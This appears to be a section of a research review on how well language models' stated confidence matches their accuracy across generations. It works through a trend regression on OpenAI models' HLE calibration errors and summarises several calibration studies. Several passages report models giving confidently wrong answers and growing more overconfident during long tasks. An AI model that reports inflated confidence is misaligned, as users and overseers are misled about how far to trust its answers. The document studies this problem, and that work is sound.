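Reasoning models vary widely in how often they decline to answer. o1-mini declined 28.5% of SimpleQA's questions and GPT-4o-mini only 0.9%, although the two knew about equally few of the answers. OpenAI suggested that o1-mini and o1-preview may use their reasoning to recognise what they don't know, but later results do not support this as a general rule. On SimpleQA Verified, o3 and o4-mini, which also reason before they answer, declined only 0.7% and 3.5% of the questions, while GPT-5 Mini declined 59.6%. The differences probably depend more on what each model learned about when to decline than on reasoning itself.

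GPT-4o's results on the two kinds of test fit the contrast. On HLE, it got under 3% of the questions right, with a mean confidence of probably around 90%. On SimpleQA, it got 35% right in Chhikara's study, with a mean confidence of about 80% at most. Because it was less confident on the test where it did much better, its confidence seems to have reflected gaps in its knowledge better than failures on expert problems, though 80% confidence at 35% accuracy is still poor recognition of missing facts. However, the two tests used different prompts, HLE also contains questions of pure recall, and its organisers chose questions that GPT-4o had failed.

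A fair test would use the same prompt to give the same models a set of factual questions and a set of reasoning problems, each chosen so that the models get about half right. If the contrast is real, AUROC should be higher on the factual questions.

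## Fitting a trend line through a few model generations

GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89 points on HLE. GPT-5.4 Pro, released less than two years later, had an error of 38 points. A straight line fitted to the results of five OpenAI models from that period reaches zero in early 2027, but the results scatter so widely that they are also compatible with no trend.

### Early findings on size and post-training

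The idea that calibration improves as models grow owes much to an Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models had the same design and training, so they differed mainly in size.

The questions came from MMLU, three smaller tests and all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench. The researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, then computed the ECE with ten bins of equal size. In almost all cases, larger models were better calibrated. Including a few solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. Across the BIG Bench tasks, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, which suggests that the improvement was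 not just a by-product of higher accuracy.

The result depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. After training on trivia, the largest model did this with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task.

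These were mostly raw language models, before the post-training that turns them into assistants. Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. These models looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which makes a model's probabilities less extreme, largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, this temperature turns 99% into about 86%. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that no such adjustment could fix.

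OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the charts mentioned in the previous section, which show that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse. They cover part of MMLU and again use the probabilities of the answer letters. OpenAI calls the decline significant but does not discuss its size.

Later work supports the finding about post-training better than the one about size. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The raw version and one trained on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper's explanation is that the first two kinds of training reward accurate probabilities and preference training does not. Among raw models, it found no significant effect of size, and even those with a billion parameters or fewer were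 well calibrated.

*LitCab* (2023) found that larger models in the same family were generally better calibrated on short answers but not necessarily on longer ones. The small and much older GPT2-XL was better calibrated than all the larger models in the comparison, though less accurate than the LLaMA models.

Some early evidence came from very few models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but a line through two points always fits perfectly, whatever caused the difference between the models.

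Growth in model size may improve calibration, but post-training often worsens it, and released models reflect both. The early studies therefore do not establish whether calibration should improve or worsen from one release to the next.

### A regression on five OpenAI models

The next table gives the HLE results for five of the OpenAI models in the earlier comparison. The last two columns come from the calculation below.

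| Model | Months since May 2024 | Calibration error | Height of the line | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 89 | 86.6 | +2.4 |
| o1 | 7 | 83 | 68.9 | +14.1 |
| o3 | 11 | 34 | 58.8 | −24.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15 | 50 | 48.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 22 | 38 | 31.0 | +7.0 |

Linear regression finds the straight line that makes the sum of the squared distances in the last column as small as possible. The calculation starts from the averages, which are 11 months and 58.8 points. For each model, one multiplies its distance from the average date by its distance from the average error. GPT-4o came 11 months before the average date and was 30.2 points above the average error, so its product is −332.2. The five products add up to −693. The squared distances from the average date add up to 274, and dividing one sum by the other gives the slope:

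$$\text{slope} = \frac{-693}{274} = -2.53 \text{ points a month.}$$

The line passes through the two averages, so at month 0 its height is $58.8 + 2.53 \times 11 = 86.6$ points.

The models' squared distances from the line add up to 870. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a typical distance of 17.0 points. The divisor is 3 rather than 5 because fitting the line already used the data to set two numbers, its height and slope.

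This scatter makes the slope uncertain. Its standard error, the typical amount by which an estimated slope would miss the true one, is

$$\frac{17.0}{\sqrt{274}} = 1.03 \text{ points a month.}$$

With a lot of data, a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. With only three degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 3.18, because the scatter is poorly known. The interval is therefore −2.53 ± 3.27, or −5.8 to +0.7 points a month. It includes zero, so the data do not rule out that OpenAI's error has no trend, or that it is falling more than twice as fast as the estimate.

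A forecast is much less certain than the slope. For month 36, which is May 2027, the line gives $86.6 - 2.53 \times 36 = -4$ points, which is impossible because an error cannot be negative. The margin of error for a single new model is

$$3.18 \times 17.0 \times \sqrt{1+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{(36-11)^2}{274}} = 101 \text{ points.}$$

The 1 under the root represents the new model's distance from the line, and the 1/5 represents uncertainty about the line's height. The last term represents uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with the square of the distance from the average date. The interval runs from −106 to +97 points, but calibration error can only be between 0 and 100.

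A curve that stays between 0 and 100 avoids impossible values, but the forecast is still uncertain. One can fit such a curve by converting each error to odds (89 becomes 89 to 11), fitting a line to the logarithm of the odds and converting the result back. The forecast for month 36 is then about 7 points, with an interval from almost 0 to 89.

### How much depends on o3

Removing o3 leaves the slope at −2.53 points a month, because o3 came out exactly at the average date and so lowers the whole line without changing its slope. But the scatter falls from 17.0 to 7.1 points, and the interval narrows to between −4.4 and −0.7. The interval now excludes zero, so someone who saw only the other four models could report a statistically significant improvement.

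Dropping o3 because it lies far from the line would be circular, since the interval is supposed to measure the scatter around the line. Han and colleagues found that o3's confidence on HLE was hardly better than random numbers, which is a reason to be suspicious of its result. But GPT-4o and o1 were almost always certain, which is no better evidence of self-knowledge, and nobody would remove them for that.

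A single drop also fits the results better than a steady decline. GPT-4o and o1 average 86 points and the three later models average 41. Replacing the line with these two averages reduces the sum of squared distances from 870 to 157. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the drop, because its date was chosen after seeing the results. Still, the slope from o3 onwards is slightly positive, at 0.1 points a month. If there was a single drop, the forecast error for May 2027 would be about 41 points, not near zero.

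### Related models and repeated entries

The interval assumes that each model's distance from the line is unrelated to the others'. This is rarely true of models from one developer, because a new model may share its predecessor's training data and methods. If a training method made GPT-5 unusually confident, for instance, GPT-5.4 Pro might be unusually confident for the same reason. Five related models provide less information about the trend than five unrelated ones, so the interval should probably be wider than the calculated one.

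In an extreme case, someone might enter all five models twice, perhaps because a leaderboard lists each at two reasoning settings with the same error. The slope would stay the same, but its interval would narrow to between −4.0 and −1.1, excluding zero only because the same evidence was counted twice.

### What else changed between the models

Even a clear downward slope would not show that greater capability had improved calibration. GPT-4o is the only one of the five models that answers without a separate reasoning stage. GPT-5.4 Pro is a more expensive version of GPT-5.4, while the GPT-5 result is for the standard version. OpenAI may also have changed how it trains models to express confidence. Capability rose alongside these changes, so the five results cannot separate their effects.

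Higher accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can be (see the section on nearly solved tests), so a line through calibration errors will tend to slope downwards when accuracy is rising.

Using the same prompt for every model does not make the comparison completely fair, because models may respond to it differently. When Han and colleagues changed a few words of their prompt, o3's error on simple mathematics fell by 15 points, while the other three models' errors stayed the same. On HLE, a 15-point change in o3's error alone would equal about six months of the fitted trend.

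### Dates, compute or capability on the horizontal axis

A model can have more than one release date. Epoch AI lists December 2024 as o3's publication date and April 2025 as the release date of the version it tested. Using the earlier date changes the slope from −2.5 to −2.1 points a month, and the interval around the new slope runs from −6.1 to +2.0.

Training compute would match the original claim about size more closely, but outsiders rarely know it. Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-4o, o3 or GPT-5.4 Pro, and it calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

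A third option is a direct measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, on which GPT-4o scores 129, o3 147, GPT-5 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro 158. It also allows comparisons between models from different developers. Nine models have both an index score and an HLE calibration error in the sources used here: these four plus Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark.

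The next table shows trend lines fitted to these nine models. The last row uses the ratio from the section on HLE instead of the calibration error. That ratio is a model's calibration error divided by the error it would have if it were always 100% confident.

| Data | Change per index point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, nine models | −1.6 points | −2.6 to −0.5 |
| Calibration error, without GPT-4o | −1.0 points | −3.3 to +1.4 |
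| Ratio to constant certainty, nine models | −0.004 | −0.020 to +0.012 |

The first row's evidence that more capable models are better calibrated depends on GPT-4o, whose index score is 17 points below the next lowest. The other eight models show no clear trend. When the measure accounts for accuracy, there is no clear trend across all nine models either, so the choice of measure alone can create or remove the trend.

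Capability also leaves large differences in calibration unexplained. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are one index point apart, but their calibration errors differ by 38 points. The index scores are uncertain too. o3's interval runs from 144 to 153 and GPT-5's from 147 to 156, so it is not certain which of the two is more capable. Ordinary regression treats these scores as exact, and errors in them usually make the slope look flatter than it is.

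### ConfidenceBench

A better way to study progress is to give many models the same test under the same conditions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with ConfidenceBench, asking each of 15 models all 200 questions three times. The benchmark has 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

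Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options with 25% confidence. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, worse than both Gemini 2.5 models, but it is a small, inexpensive model, so this comparison partly reflects size.

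Similar Brier scores can come from different levels of accuracy. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 with 70.5% accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored almost the same with 82.7% accuracy. If each had stated their average accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying their confidence by question therefore improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040.

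How a test scores refusals also affects comparisons between developers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence. Most refusals were to questions about the wording of books, often for copyright reasons, and they came mainly from OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models. HLE's judge would have recorded the same refusals as wrong answers with 100% confidence if they gave no percentage. A developer's copyright policy could therefore make its models look well or badly calibrated, depending on the test.

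### Predicting success before starting a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their confidence before they attempted a task. In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench, then tried to solve the task in a separate conversation. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where models had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its reasoning before giving its estimate.

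All the models were overconfident, but most could tell better than chance which tasks they would solve. The researchers ordered the models in each family by general capability. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each increase in capability, and AUROC tended to rise. The GPT and Llama models showed no trend in either measure.

The Claude result agrees with the gradual fall in Anthropic's ratio on HLE. The GPT result conflicts with the downward line through OpenAI's HLE errors, although the models and conditions were different. Claude models improved, but most had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

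In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine coding contracts in a row. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, and the researchers chose tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of solving the next one. Models saw the results of the contracts they had accepted. After eight contracts, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. But some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to accept fewer contracts and earned more. Their choices made sense given their estimates, so the main problem was that the estimates were too high.

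In the third experiment, ten models worked through multi-step software tasks and gave a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Anthropic's progress on one-step tasks did not prevent its models from growing more overconfident during longer ones, so a forecast based on either kind of task could be wrong about the other.

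### The September 2026 audit

Few published studies report the confidence of models as recent as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested both, along with leading models from four other companies, on 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with a folder that also contained irrelevant ones.

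Sánchez divided the answers into four ranges of stated confidence and published the accuracy in each. The next table combines those figures with the formulas from the first section:

| Model and documents | Overconfidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 2 points | 10 points |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 8 points | 13 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 16 points | 16 points |
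| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 19 points | 21 points |

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers and got 83% of them right. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more. Its answers in the highest range had an average confidence of 94.5% and were right 94.8% of the time, but its answers with 80% to 89% confidence were right only 65% of the time.

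These errors are much smaller than those on HLE, but the questions were much easier for the models, so the difference is not evidence of progress. The test is also short, so at GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, the margin of error on overconfidence is about 7 points if the three attempts at each question are independent, and about 12 if all three always give the same result.

The grading adds further uncertainty. The grading program rejected some correct answers for being in an unexpected form, such as a different date format. A more flexible version changed 46 of nearly 1,500 answers from wrong to right. With the full folder, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%, but the figure was about 50% under a provisional regrading that included human review. Two of the 41 questions were also faulty.

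The six models tended to fail on the same questions, even though they came from different companies. With the full folder, the average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under the provisional one. Testing models from several developers is better than testing one family, but the results are still not fully independent. Sánchez does not rank the models because most of the differences between them could be due to chance.

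### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

Developers increasingly let users choose how long a model reasons, so a trend across generations could partly reflect the settings evaluators chose. Comparing one model at several settings isolates this effect, but the results seem to conflict.

In ConfidenceBench, more reasoning generally went with better scores. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead conclude in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that reasoning models become more overconfident when they reason for longer. They varied the reasoning effort of two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on five sets of questions and measured the ECE of their stated confidence.

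Separating the results by test resolves much of the disagreement. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised the two models' average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered their ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. Averaged over all five tests, longer reasoning improved calibration. The conclusion about overconfidence applies mainly to tests where longer reasoning improved accuracy little, and to questions that the models got wrong.

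This pattern makes sense because a model can correct a calculation by working through it again, but thinking for longer won't give it a birthday or award winner it doesn't know. Longer thinking may just produce more arguments for a guess. Confidence probably rose even on GPQA. If those percentages are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, the 10.8-point gain in accuracy would have lowered the ECE by the same amount with no change in confidence. The ECE fell by only 5.5 points, which implies that mean confidence rose by about 5 points.

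The choice of measure also explains part of the conflict. A rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% can by itself improve the Brier score by 0.028, which is more than GPT-5's score improved between low and standard effort. The small difference between standard and high effort could easily be due to chance on a test of 200 questions.

Comparisons between different models are inconclusive. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, but on the long software tasks used by Barkan and colleagues, reasoning models were no better at predicting their own success. Reasoning models also differ from chat models in much more than how long they think. The two experiments that vary effort within one model are therefore more informative, though they cover only three models, all now old.

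Mei and colleagues also gave each model's reasoning to a fresh session and asked it to find flaws before stating a new confidence level. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Evaluators fitting a trend line should report the effort setting and keep it comparable across generations. If an early model is run at low effort and a later one at high effort, the line would tend to show improvement on reasoning problems and could show decline on factual questions.

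### Missing results in developers' reports

Developers could provide much better data, since they can test every version of a model before and after post-training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, looked for calibration results in the reports on more than two dozen releases since GPT-4, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Some reports included accuracy on SimpleQA, but the researchers found none that compared a model's confidence with its accuracy.

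The smaller review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none either, so it is unlikely that both teams simply overlooked such results.

Hu and colleagues' list omits Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, although they describe it as covering every major frontier release. The survey dates from November 2026, but the list ends with Claude 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The survey is therefore strong evidence of a common practice up to early 2026, but it does not show what the newest reports contain.

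It also covers only the documents that accompany a release. This excludes papers such as OpenAI's SimpleQA paper, which includes calibration curves for GPT-4o and o1-preview. Such papers are useful, but they appear irregularly and use different tests, so they do not form a series that anyone could extend.

Hu and colleagues argue that developers should restore the practice because more capable models will not automatically be better calibrated. They rely partly on a 2025 study by Steven Cao and colleagues, which found that models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters accumulated errors at essentially the same rate as they wrote longer texts. Error accumulation is a different property from calibration, so the study supports their argument only indirectly. The damage that post-training does to calibration is more direct evidence, though developers may have since learned to avoid it.

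### What data would support a forecast

The first requirement is a fixed test, hard enough that the best models will stay well short of a perfect score throughout the forecast period. The questions, answer key, grader and prompt should stay the same for every model. If the evaluator finds an error in the key, they should regrade every model's saved answers. Keeping the questions private would reduce the chance that later models have seen them in training.

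The precision of the trend depends more on the number of models than on the number of questions. On HLE, the random choice of questions shifts a large calibration error by only about 2 points, but the five OpenAI models typically lie 17 points from the trend line fitted to them. With that much scatter and a similar spread of release dates, estimating the slope to within 1 point a month would require about 23 unrelated models.

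Even if the trend line were known exactly, it would not predict a single new model well. If models still scattered by 17 points around it, the margin of error for the next one would be about 33 points. To narrow that margin, researchers would have to explain the scatter, for example by recording each model's developer, reasoning effort and post-training. The most useful data would include several versions of the same model that differ only in reasoning effort or only in post-training.

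Repeated runs show how much of the scatter comes from a model's inconsistency. They matter most when errors are small or the test is short, as with ConfidenceBench. Repeating the test with several different prompts would show whether a model's calibration depends on a particular wording, which identical runs cannot show.

Finally, researchers should register their prediction before the next model is released. They should state the test, the settings, the measure, how they will treat refusals and the rule for excluding a model, then give a forecast with an interval. This would prevent them from deciding afterwards that an inconvenient result like o3's does not count.

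Forecasters should also compare the trend line with the simple assumption that the next model will have the same calibration error as the last one. A line through GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 would have predicted a calibration error of 18 points for GPT-5.4 Pro. The actual figure was 38, so the line would have missed by 20 points. Assuming no change from GPT-5's 50 points would have missed by only 12.
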